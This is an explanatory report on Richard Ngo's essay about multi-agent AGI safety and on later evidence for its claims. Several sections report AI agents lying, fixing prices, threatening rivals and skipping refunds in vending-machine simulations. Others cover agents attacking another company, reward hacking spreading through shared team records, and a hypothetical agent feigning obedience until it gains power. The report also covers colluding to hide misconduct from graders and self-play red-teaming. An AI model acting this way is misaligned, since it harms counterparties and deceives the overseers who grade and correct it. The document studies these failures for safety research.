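# Richard Ngo's "Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety"

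## The post and its eight claims

*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* is a short essay that Richard Ngo published on 7 January 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It is about how the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, change when there are many such systems instead of one. Other writers had already made a number of closely related arguments on this subject that were easy to confuse. Ngo separated them into eight claims, four about how developers train AGIs and four about what happens once AGIs are in use, and briefly argued for each. According to a profile of Ngo by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, and is now an independent researcher on multi-agent intelligence.

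### Terms

Ngo wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary. AGI has no exact definition. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he described it to Filan as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence humans have. He added that nobody yet understands in detail what general intelligence is.

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour by giving it tasks and adjusting it according to a score, rather than writing the behaviour by hand. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. In reinforcement learning, the system, or agent, takes actions in an environment and receives reward for the results. Multi-agent training adds other learning agents to the environment, and the agent competes or cooperates with them. For example, a program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself. As the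 program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games at about the right level of difficulty. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises by itself because the other agents keep improving. Ngo took the term from a 2019 paper by Joel Leibo and three co-authors. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage of training that adapts an already capable model to particular tasks. Deployment is when people put the finished system to work.

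Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Ngo told Filan that by "aligned" he meant, roughly, an obedient system, one that follows the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next instruction. By "misaligned" he meant power-seeking. Critch, a Berkeley researcher whose 2020 overview of AI research areas is Ngo's source for claim 7, distinguished getting an AI to *try* to do what a person or institution wants from getting it to *succeed*. All of these definitions describe a relation between one system and whoever it serves. They leave out other people's systems, and claim 7 depends on that omission.

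In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) supplied a notation for the wider situation. They treated the use of AI as delegation and labelled each case by the number of human parties, then the number of AI systems. Single/single delegation is one person or group relying on one AI, single/multi is one relying on many AIs, multi/single is many people or groups relying on one AI, and multi/multi is many relying on many. A "single" human party can be an institution if it is organised well enough for an AI system to deal with it as if it were one person.

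The claims about deployment use two more terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of something comparably bad. A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has a reason not to. For example, two firms might earn 3 each if both test their products properly and 1 each if neither does. If only one tests, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each firm earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both skip them and earn 1 each instead of 3.

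### One AGI or many

Much of the safety writing before 2021 pictured one AGI and one set of designers. Critch and Krueger observed that most of the technical research cited as relevant to AI catastrophe dealt with single/single delegation. They thought this understandable, since that case is simpler to think about and getting an AI to do what even one person wants was still hard in many domains. David Manheim, in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also regretted that safety researchers paid little attention to failures involving several agents. He accepted the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, that a singleton (one AI with no serious rival) was the more important source of existential risk. He studied multi-agent failures anyway because they could already occur among the narrower systems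 that companies were deploying.

Researchers had long considered alternatives to the single-AGI picture. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Arnold and Dakara define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and cite Bostrom's discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The economist Robin Hanson had long argued that progress in AI would be spread across many developers. Ngo's essay originally opened by talking about moving beyond the standard single-AGI paradigm. After a commenter objected that safety researchers had been discussing multipolar outcomes for a long time, Ngo replaced this with the more modest observation that many arguments concern how interactions among AGIs affect risk.

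Several of the claims come from Ngo's earlier work. In 2020 he began a sequence of posts, *Shaping safer goals*, about ways to give agents safer motivations without specifying exactly what they should want, especially when they learn among other agents. He called all of its proposals speculative brainstorming. The opening post, *Multi-agent safety*, contains much of the reasoning behind claims 1 and 3, and *AGIs as collectives* contains that behind claim 6.

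### The list

In Ngo's order, and in slightly shortened wording, the claims about training are these:

1. Multi-agent training is one of the likeliest ways to build AGI. Competition and cooperation with other humans drove the evolution of human intelligence, and could do the same for a machine's.
2. Multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. Agents that compete may learn to deceive, to manipulate and to want power.
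3. Standard safety techniques will not work in multi-agent training. Most of them rely on a safe reward function, and among many agents the reward function may have only a loose and unpredictable hold on what each one learns.
4. Multi-agent training makes important new safety techniques possible. Agents might learn the norms of a group, for example, or learn to be obedient.

The claims about deployment follow:

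5. The first AGIs will arrive in a world that already contains many AIs nearly as good. A slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make, so somebody tends to make it first.
6. Developers will deploy AGIs as collectives. They will have strong incentives to copy a finished AGI many times, and copies that share what they learn will get more done.
7. Lack of coordination among deployed AGIs is a major source of existential risk. AIs that each serve a different person or group could together produce a disaster that none of their users wanted.
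8. Conflict among deployed AGIs could cause suffering on a large scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, worries especially about extortion, in which a powerful agent makes a terrible threat and then carries it out.

The "collectives" in claim 6 are collective AGIs. Ngo uses this term for a group of AIs, each generally intelligent by itself, whose joint work one can view as the work of a single system. He first called this a population AGI but changed the name to match Bostrom's usage.

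Ngo thought every claim interesting enough to deserve more work, but did not believe that all of them were "true as stated". He mainly doubted claim 7, because he had seen "little compelling explanation" of why interactions among many *aligned* AIs might be catastrophic. The usual arguments about misaligned AI explain how things could go badly if one of the AIs seeks power for itself, but not how a catastrophe could happen when every system does what its own user intends and nearly all of those users would presumably prefer to avoid it.

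He took a similar view a year later, telling Filan that many copies of an AGI would be aligned if the original was, and that researchers should solve the single-agent problem first, without counting on "messy multi-agent dynamics" to make things go well. He did expect interactions among many AGIs to affect how deployment goes. Asked how he divided his concern about existential risk from advanced AI, he assigned about half to alignment, a quarter to alignment-related governance failures, and a quarter to misuse or to conflicts set off by major technological change.

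*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* separates its claims, so readers could disagree with one at a time. In the comments, one reader found the essay compelling but was not yet persuaded of claims 5 and 6, while another found all eight reasonable but doubted claim 1 the most.

### How the claims depend on one another

Ngo explained each claim separately and said little about which ones depend on others. Claims 2 and 3 depend on claim 1, because the danger of training agents among other agents, and the failure of safety techniques under that method, matter only if someone builds AGI that way. But claim 1 does not have to be wholly true for them to matter. Developers might use multi-agent training in only one of several stages, and an agent could still acquire dangerous motivations at that stage. Ngo doubted that fine-tuning on real-world tasks would be enough to override those motivations.

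The reasoning behind claim 3 also applies somewhat more broadly than its wording suggests. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo noted that a sufficiently complex environment can challenge a lone agent in the same ways that rivals would. Some of the problems he foresaw could therefore arise even when an agent trains alone.

Claim 2 describes a danger of multi-agent training, and claim 4 describes a benefit. They are compatible because claim 2 is about what agents are likely to learn from competing with one another, while claim 4 is about what a careful designer could do with the same set-up, such as arranging an environment in which agents do well by following instructions. Anyone who accepts both has to weigh the benefit against the danger. Claim 4 also doesn't depend on claim 1, since a good enough safety technique would be a reason to choose multi-agent training even if another method were an easier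 way to AGI.

All four deployment claims could be true even if every training claim were false. Claim 6 is the clearest example, since a company could train a single AGI with no other agents in its environment and then run a million copies of it. Ngo argued in *AGIs as collectives* that the incentive to copy a useful system does not depend on how its developers trained it, and that copies producing new knowledge will work more efficiently if they are in contact. Multi-agent training would make their collaboration easier, but he expected generally intelligent systems to learn to work together without it.

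Claim 6 does not depend on claim 5 either. A developer far ahead of every competitor could deploy an enormous collective in a world with no other AI nearly as good. Conversely, a dozen competitors could each run one system. The difference matters for claim 7, because a collective working for one owner is a case of single/multi delegation, and its members have no rival owners to serve. Critch is concerned with many owners as well as many AIs. If claim 5 is true, the nearly-as-good systems are likely to have different owners. Selling copies of a single system would also lead to many owners, and Critch and Krueger expected the creators of any powerful AI system to have economic reasons to sell copies to outside buyers.

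Claim 7 is meant to hold even if every AI is aligned to its own user, whereas the danger in claim 2 is that the AI itself has bad motivations. Completely solving single/single alignment would therefore remove most of the concern behind claim 2 but would not weaken claim 7. A person can also accept the first six claims and still reject claim 7, for instance because they expect people with capable, obedient AIs to coordinate well enough to avoid disaster.

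Claim 8 also requires more than one party, but it concerns a different harm. A conflict could cause immense suffering, which is separate from human extinction because each could happen without the other. Alignment doesn't automatically protect against this, because a threat works by being as unwelcome as possible to its target. Threats against an AI that shares human values would therefore tend to involve things that humans find terrible.

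Ngo grouped the claims into training and deployment. This report also groups them by the kind of statement each one makes. Claims 1, 5 and 6 are forecasts about how developers will build and deploy AGI, and what AI companies have done since 2021 is direct evidence for or against them. Claims 2, 7 and 8 describe dangers that could arise under certain conditions, so they can be true even if those conditions never occur. The evidence on them comes mainly from experiments on less capable systems, historical analogies and theory. Claims 3 and 4 are about safety methods, and researchers can test them by trying the methods. Claim 3 could also count as a danger, since a safety technique that fails is dangerous to anyone who relies on it. But it fits better with the methods, because a single standard technique that kept working among many competing agents would be strong evidence against claim 3 and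 would not affect claims 7 and 8.

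## Claims 1 to 4: training AGI among other agents

### Claim 1: multi-agent training as a likely route

Building an AGI by machine learning requires a curriculum, a series of datasets or environments from which a system can learn general cognitive skills. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo observed that researchers gave curricula much less attention than new algorithms, and suggested that a good enough curriculum might be very hard to design. The agents of 2020 did very well at Go, StarCraft and predicting text, but did not seem to have very general skills.

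In the autocurriculum that Leibo and co-authors described in 2019, the agents supply the curriculum, which offers a way around this problem. Each agent in a shared environment has to adapt as the others change, and whatever it learns becomes a new problem for the rest. Ngo thought autocurricula had been crucial in training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2.

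Ngo's core argument drew on human evolution. Competition gave our ancestors challenges of about the right difficulty. Cooperation made language useful, and sharing ideas let people accumulate skills and knowledge. He compared this history to a long "pretraining" phase followed by brief fine-tuning. Evolution gave humans abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds, but it selected for almost none of the tasks people now do for money. People learn those tasks in a few years. An AI that had acquired the same general skills among other agents might need just as little extra training to do useful work.

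AI companies have since built their most capable models in two stages like these, but with a different curriculum. A large language model first learns to predict text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, lists the training data as public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training and fine-tuning then turned the model into an assistant. At the leading companies, this second stage includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. The first stage doesn't require a population of rival agents, but it produces the breadth that Ngo found missing in 2020. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a single model, on software engineering, mathematics, legal work, medicine and biology.

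So far, then, claim 1 has been a poor forecast of where general ability comes from. Language models don't go through the social evolution that Ngo described, but they still benefit from it indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text owe their language and much of their knowledge to that process of competition and cooperation.

Developers have begun to add multi-agent training at the later stage. Will Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* in August 2026 that the only kind publicly known was subagent training, in which a model learns to do part of a larger job assigned by an orchestrator, a model that divides up the work. Anderson expected more of it, in more complex forms, as companies prepare agents for larger tasks. Subagents share a job rather than compete in an escalating contest, so this training differs considerably from an autocurriculum.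 Researchers have also revived self-play to make already capable language models safer (see claim 4). These uses are modest compared with what Ngo imagined, but they are enough for claims 2 and 3 to matter.

### Claim 2: competition, deception and honesty

Humans deceive, manipulate and seek power, and Ngo found it plausible that many of these traits developed because humans competed with each other. Similarly, if an agent competing for reward does better whenever it has more resources or allies, training will reinforce gathering resources and building coalitions in nearly every situation it meets, until it wants these things for their own sake. Ngo distinguished this explanation of how an agent comes to have goals from Bostrom's argument that an agent that already has goals has a reason to acquire resources, almost whatever those goals are. He thought an AGI trained only to answer questions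 or do other limited tasks would be safer and less goal-directed.

One commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* replied that honesty, like deception, arose from living among other agents. If so, a system trained alone to give answers that human judges reward would not obviously be less deceptive than one trained among other agents. The commenter leaned towards optimism. Another reader answered that honesty evolved because groups benefited from ways to make binding commitments or discourage lying. A single agent learning in a more or less fixed environment of humans doesn't face that pressure. Agents that evolve together can face it, but the conditions that favour cooperation over competition seemed fragile to this reader, who expected deception to win by default even among AIs.

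To show how fragile, the same reader quoted an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Suppose you carry a rare gene that makes you jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one-in-ten chance of drowning yourself. In 100 such rescues about ten rescuers die, and ten copies of the gene are lost with them. If each child is the rescuer's own child, brother or sister, about 50 of the 100 children carry the gene too, so the rescues save five copies for every one lost. The ratio falls with more distant relatives:

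| Child in the river | Chance that the child carries the gene | Copies saved per copy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Own child, brother or sister | 1/2 | 5 |
| Grandchild or nephew | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| First cousin once removed | 1/16 | about 0.6 |

Rescuing a child makes the gene more common only if the child's chance of carrying it is above one in ten. Saving a first cousin makes it only slightly more common, and saving that cousin's child makes it rarer. Haldane added that selection favours such genes only in small populations.

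Part of this carries over to AI. Self-sacrifice for others, or honesty when a lie would bring an advantage, will die out in training unless the benefits somehow return to whatever produces the behaviour. But kinship is much less important in most AI training, which adjusts an agent's parameters towards whatever earned reward rather than breeding agents. Training will not reinforce sacrifices between two copies of one model if each earns reward only for its own results, even though the copies are more alike than any brothers and Haldane's arithmetic implies they should make great sacrifices for each other. A shared reward, however, will reinforce helpfulness even between quite different models. The scoring rule, which a designer can choose, therefore has the role that relatedness has in Haldane's river example. His arithmetic applies more directly to methods that copy the highest-scoring agents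 and discard the rest.

The optimist also asked whether AIs might evolve to be honest with other AIs but not with humans. Nobody in the thread settled this. Sharing a reward gives the members of a team a reason to be honest with each other, but so far no reason to be honest with anyone else.

### A test of claim 2: the vending machines

Experiments with simulated businesses provide some evidence on claim 2. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents over long periods, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at one location. According to notes on the tests titled *Andon Labs*, the instructions given to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, threatened the less profitable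 agents with shutdown. Anderson described how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 offers a partial explanation. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no clear instances of the earlier conduct in Vending-Bench 2, the single-player version. But Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily than Opus 4.7 and negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

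The improvement was partial and short-lived. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next Claude model, Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 later set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

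These results only partly support claim 2. Anthropic linked dishonesty to training against adversaries, which is close to what Ngo predicted. But that training also covered business skills, so the adversaries may not have been the cause, and a new model also differs from the last one in other ways. Andon Labs had seen similar conduct in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Agents also seem to fix prices with little encouragement. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each one to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by matching one another's publicly listed prices to the penny.

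Running in a simulation may also have encouraged bad behaviour. Fable 5 sometimes justified skipping a payment by saying that its customers were only part of a simulation. But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", though later in the same run it considered proposing it anyway. Bad behaviour did not reliably help Fable 5 either. It finished behind both of its competitors in the Arena, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

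Cooperative training can also go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's agents jointly attacked another company, and OpenAI believes that subagent training, which is cooperative, helped make them defer to one another. Anderson also warned about mixing cooperation with competition by having agents work on a common task but rewarding each according to how much it seems to have contributed. An agent would then have reason to claim credit falsely, or to hide its work so that others can't take credit for it.

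### Claim 3: what the reward function controls

Claim 3 is that rewards only loosely determine what agents learn when they train among other agents. Ngo's case for it drew on a 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues about open-ended environments. If agents in a virtual world are rewarded only for gathering food, they might work out the physics of their world, invent new ways to communicate or form coalitions to get more than their rivals, even though none of these skills is in the reward function. Ngo expected researchers to use such a reward function anyway, because they would want agents to have these skills and would find it much harder to recognise and reward them directly. He contrasted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained specifically to produce language, with humans, who developed language because it indirectly helped them to survive and reproduce.

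One remedy would be to penalise bad behaviour. Researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, which could help identify what to penalise. But these methods generally assume that the agent is doing a task people want done. In a simulated world, it may be unclear what counts as bad. An agent that takes another's virtual food could be misbehaving or simply playing well. A commenter on *Eight claims* added that people have a clear idea of what harmful manipulation of a human looks like, but do not know how to detect agents manipulating one another.

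Ngo illustrated his doubts about fine-tuning with an agent that learns to hoard resources because hoarding is useful throughout its early training. Its developers then fine-tune it to be a chief executive that doesn't hoard anything for itself. The agent could give up its old goal, or it could work out that the best way to get resources in the long run is to act obediently until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in either case. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to pretend, because that takes only one additional inference, while giving up the goal means undoing something that training reinforced over a very long time.

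Ngo proposed training agents for obedience during the long early phase. A commenter objected that this had the same problem, because an agent that already wants to survive and acquire resources may learn to follow instructions as a means to those ends, without ever valuing obedience for its own sake. Ngo shared the concern but hoped that timing would make a large difference. Fine-tuning an agent to be a chief executive might begin 99% of the way through training, whereas obedience training might begin 20% of the way through. He thought 99% was probably an underestimate, because the last 10,000 years of civilisation are far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. Trainers could also deliberately give instructions that oppose the agent's existing motivations, which is much harder to do while the agent is running a company.

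Another reader doubted that agents would learn the intended lesson. If simulated agents are told to jump and selected for staying off the ground longest, they will learn to leap from cliffs. Some may obey only because they fear being killed, and that fear will end when they leave the simulation. If agents obey a voice from the sky, others can exploit this by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", so the survivors will be those that distrust any instruction not in exactly the usual form. A training process would have to distinguish obedience to an instruction's intention, which is what Ngo wanted, from obedience to its wording.

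Current training methods remove some of these difficulties but not others. Predicting text does not reward a system for hoarding, so the long first stage of training is less likely to instil the motives that worried Ngo. Post-training tasks also resemble the work people want done, which makes good behaviour easier to define. But developers do most of their safety training late, closer to the chief executive's case than to Ngo's 20%. Models also learn unintended lessons without rival agents. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during its training, which included coding environments.

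The Opus 4.7 episode is mixed evidence for claim 3. Ordinary methods partly worked, because Anthropic could link the dishonesty to particular training and drop that training. But the company had not yet found a way to keep the business skills without the dishonesty, and said it was working on one. Anderson argued that adding another model to grade agents for misconduct would not be enough. As long as misconduct earns high reward, agents will be under pressure to do it more subtly or collude in hiding it from the grader.

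### Claim 4: safety techniques that use other agents

Some methods of making AI safe only work with more than one agent. Ngo's main example was research by Gillian Hadfield and others on learning group-level norms. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, often because breaking it brings a penalty. An agent can learn norms by discovering which conduct other agents tolerate and which they punish, so it can't learn them this way if it is trained alone. It will learn a group's bad norms just as readily as its good ones, so the designer still has to choose which agents it trains with.

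Anthropic's 2026 work on multi-agent systems shows why this might be useful. In one experiment, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the less capable Sonnet models fell to 62%. All the models tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives. Anthropic thought they were not disposed to act on this unprompted because they had learned from the record of human cooperation without experiencing the pressures that shaped it. The company called for environments that "exert the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on us". This applies Ngo's evolutionary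 argument to the goal of safety instead of intelligence.

Ngo also cited assistance games, an idea from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which treats training as a game between a person and a machine. In the usual version, only the person knows the goal, but the machine is scored on how well it achieves it. This gives the machine a reason to observe the person, ask questions and accept correction. The second agent is a human, so this is multi-agent training only in a broad sense.

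Ngo's own suggestion was to select for obedience. In the simplest version, humans or their avatars give agents instructions in the virtual environment, and the agents receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Some instructions might even be to do things that people would never want done in reality, so that following instructions is the only habit that is consistently rewarded. The instructions should also come very directly from humans. Ngo thought evolution had failed to make people care about spreading their genes because the idea was too abstract for their motivational systems to learn, and he hoped that plain commands would avoid a similar failure.

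In *Safety via selection for obedience* (2020) he considered how the environment could encourage this. Suppose one agent is powerful but sees little, while a weaker partner sees much more and shares its goal. The powerful agent will do better if it follows its partner's instructions. Tasks that require large-scale coordination, or a permanent record that all the agents can consult, could make such cooperation more valuable. The success of this approach depends on whether a habit of obeying a well-informed partner extends to obeying humans, who may know less than the agent does and want something different.

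The most concrete results come from language models. The usual way to red-team a model is to attack a fixed version of it, collect the successful attacks and train a later version to resist them. An attacker that faces a fixed target keeps finding the same few weaknesses. Natasha Jaques and colleagues instead trained attacker and defender together (Jaques 2025, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*). The defender learns to resist each attack soon after the attacker finds it, so the attacker has to look for new ones.

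One model plays both attacker and defender, under different instructions, and can reason privately before writing in either role. The game begins from a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. A reward model, a second model trained to score replies, judges each reply for harm and for refusal. The defender loses if it writes something harmful or refuses a harmless request, so it cannot win by refusing everything. Self-play produced much more varied attacks than training an attacker alone, which kept returning to requests for phishing and disinformation campaigns. Across a range of tests, the models trained this way produced up to 95% fewer harmful outputs than versions of the same models that had received standard safety training, with only 5% more refusals. Scores on tests of general ability did not fall and sometimes improved.

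The 95% figure is the best result, not an average. Jaques also described a theoretical guarantee based on Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If some prompt could still draw out a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by using it, so no such prompt remains at equilibrium. The guarantee holds only if training reaches equilibrium, and it covers only answers the reward model scores as harmful.

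In a later talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques gave a broader reason for this approach. Standard safety training treats the user as a fixed part of the environment, but real users adapt to the model and change what they try. On that view, safety training has to be multi-agent even for a model that talks to only one person at a time.

This is good evidence for claim 4, and it also shows that claim 3 is too broad as worded. A reward model, which is a standard safety tool, kept working here while two agents competed. It worked because the game is narrow, and each exchange ends in a reply that the reward model can judge. Ngo's virtual world has no comparable point at which to judge the agents. The experiment also leaves the concern behind claim 2 in place, since the same model that learns to resist harmful requests is rewarded for inventing them.

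## Claims 5 and 6: many rival systems, and systems made of many copies

### Claim 5: the slightly worse version

Ngo took his main argument for claim 5 from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. As *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* presents it, the argument has four steps:

1. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI.
2. For most things, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version than to make the thing itself.
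3. The worse version may be slower, more expensive, less reliable or less general, and its makers can usually choose which of these faults to accept.
4. If many people are trying, and the worse version is easier to make and almost as good, somebody will make it before anybody makes the better one.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) used this reasoning to argue that a "slow takeoff" was more likely than a sudden breakthrough by a small group. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than current growth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expected it to double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

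The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "almost as good". A worse version nearly always comes first, but it may be much worse. Chimpanzee-like apes came before humans, and the fairly modest difference between an individual ape and an individual human became enormous once humans began to accumulate culture. If AGI has a threshold like that, the systems just below it will arrive earlier but still be far less capable than those above it. The argument also doesn't establish who makes the worse versions, and one company could make all of them.

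Hanson's view helps with this second problem. He calls progress lumpy if it arrives in a few large advances instead of many small ones. A large advance may put one team far ahead of its rivals, while small ones leave the teams close together. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson wrote that advances are rarely very lumpy and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technique secret for long. He earlier told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also thought it was probably at least a century away, which now looks very unlikely, but his view of lumpiness doesn't depend on that estimate.

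Both arguments fail if one project quickly gets far ahead of the others. One commenter on Ngo's essay found claim 5 reasonable only if progress is continuous. Yudkowsky, who had debated the question with Hanson for years, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. Hanson quotes him in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* as saying that this Go program discarded everything people had learned about the game and played better as a result. Yudkowsky also stressed how fast it improved, even though it couldn't redesign itself. But a program that learns only Go doesn't need the varied skills that an AGI would have to acquire. A better reason for concern is that an AI could speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months keeps growing.

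So far, no developer seems to have pulled far ahead. Anderson notes that in August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had attacked another company. The day before, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real-world attack during testing. Later that month, OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

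Public models may understate how far behind the followers are, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI, quoted by Cyber Daily, described one model involved in its incident as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then on sale. The true gaps match the public ones if every company holds its models back for the same time, and are larger if the leader holds back longer. Claim 5 seems to describe the present well, but a short lead stays short only while the leader's progress doesn't speed up much more than its rivals'.

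### Claim 6: one mind or many

Claim 6 depends less on forecasting, because running another copy of an AGI costs a small fraction of what it cost to train the first. Ngo drew an analogy between humanity and a group of copies that share their knowledge. In *AGIs as collectives*, he wrote that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans built up a culture together, which made the group far more intelligent than its members, and not because any single human was clever enough to take over the world.

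Ngo distinguished a collective AGI from a single AGI whose modules are trained together towards one objective, and from a network of AI services, each trained for a different task. The members of a collective are more alike than either modules or services, and may begin as exact copies. Each is generally intelligent, so it can change roles, and each could have large-scale goals of its own. Nobody trains the members as a unit, and they cooperate because it suits each of them.

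Ngo then asked whether such a collective would be safer than one AGI able to do the same amount of high-level intellectual work. He compared them in four ways.

The first was interpretability, or how easily people can understand what is happening inside the system. Members of a collective need a common language, which people might be able to read, whereas modules can develop private ways of passing information. But members could also exchange raw data very quickly, so Ngo suggested limiting how much they can send. Donald Hobson, commenting on *AGIs as collectives*, argued that a tight limit would show which information the agents considered most important but would also push them to compress their messages, and that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone without the key.

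Ngo thought a collective could reorganise itself much more easily than a single system could, just as people can change how they hold a meeting but not how their brains work. He also thought a collective would be less efficient, and expected one human with a brain twice the normal size to be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. Hobson doubted the difference in flexibility, since many of the reasons why brains are hard to modify don't apply to AI.

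A collective looked harder to retrain than a single AGI. Developers can train a single AGI on a new objective the same way they trained it on the old one, but in a group it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. Ngo cited a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues that describes one form of this problem. An agent that starts learning a new skill gets in the others' way, the team's reward falls, and the agent learns to stop trying. Today's groups largely avoid this difficulty because they are usually copies of one model, so the developer can retrain that model and replace every copy at once.

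Ngo was least sure about agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals of its own. Members with different goals may work against each other and make the group less single-minded. But competition among them could also lead the group to dangerous behaviour that no member intended, much as competition between companies makes the world less safe for chimpanzees. He concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the individual members, and that it was unclear which kind of AGI to prefer if the training method is the same.

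Hobson's larger objection was that there may be no clear line between one AI and many. He gave the example of iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which a system learns to imitate a person assisted by earlier versions of that system. The result may be a single neural network, but if the imitation were perfect, it would also be equivalent to a vast number of people consulting one another. Hobson suggested two tests for whether a system is several agents. One is whether its parts have different ultimate goals, so that they have to outguess each other. The other is whether both halves would keep pursuing goals if somebody cut every cable between them. He also listed nine degrees of relatedness between AIs, from exact duplicates, through copies of one network with separate memories, to systems with different designs.

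Most current groups are near the middle of that list, and the two tests can disagree about them. Copies of one model that divide up a job would pass the cable test, since each would keep working, but they share a goal. The number of AIs in a group is therefore a poor guide to how the group will behave. This doesn't refute claim 6, which is about how people will use AGIs.

### How groups of agents behave now

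AI companies already run many copies of each model, and have begun to have them work together on long tasks. Google (2026) describes teams of agents that collaborate and criticise each other's work for hours or days. Teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But working together does not always help much. Anderson cites an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

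Contact between agents also spreads bad habits, such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

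Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's previous work, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats on view:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
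| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and two open models followed the crowd to some extent. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other researchers had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

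A third of team agents cheated in the opening round. Vaid describes these first cheats as spontaneous because the record was still empty, but they were caused by a sentence in the team instructions, not by the team itself. The sentence said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated once Vaid removed it from their instructions.

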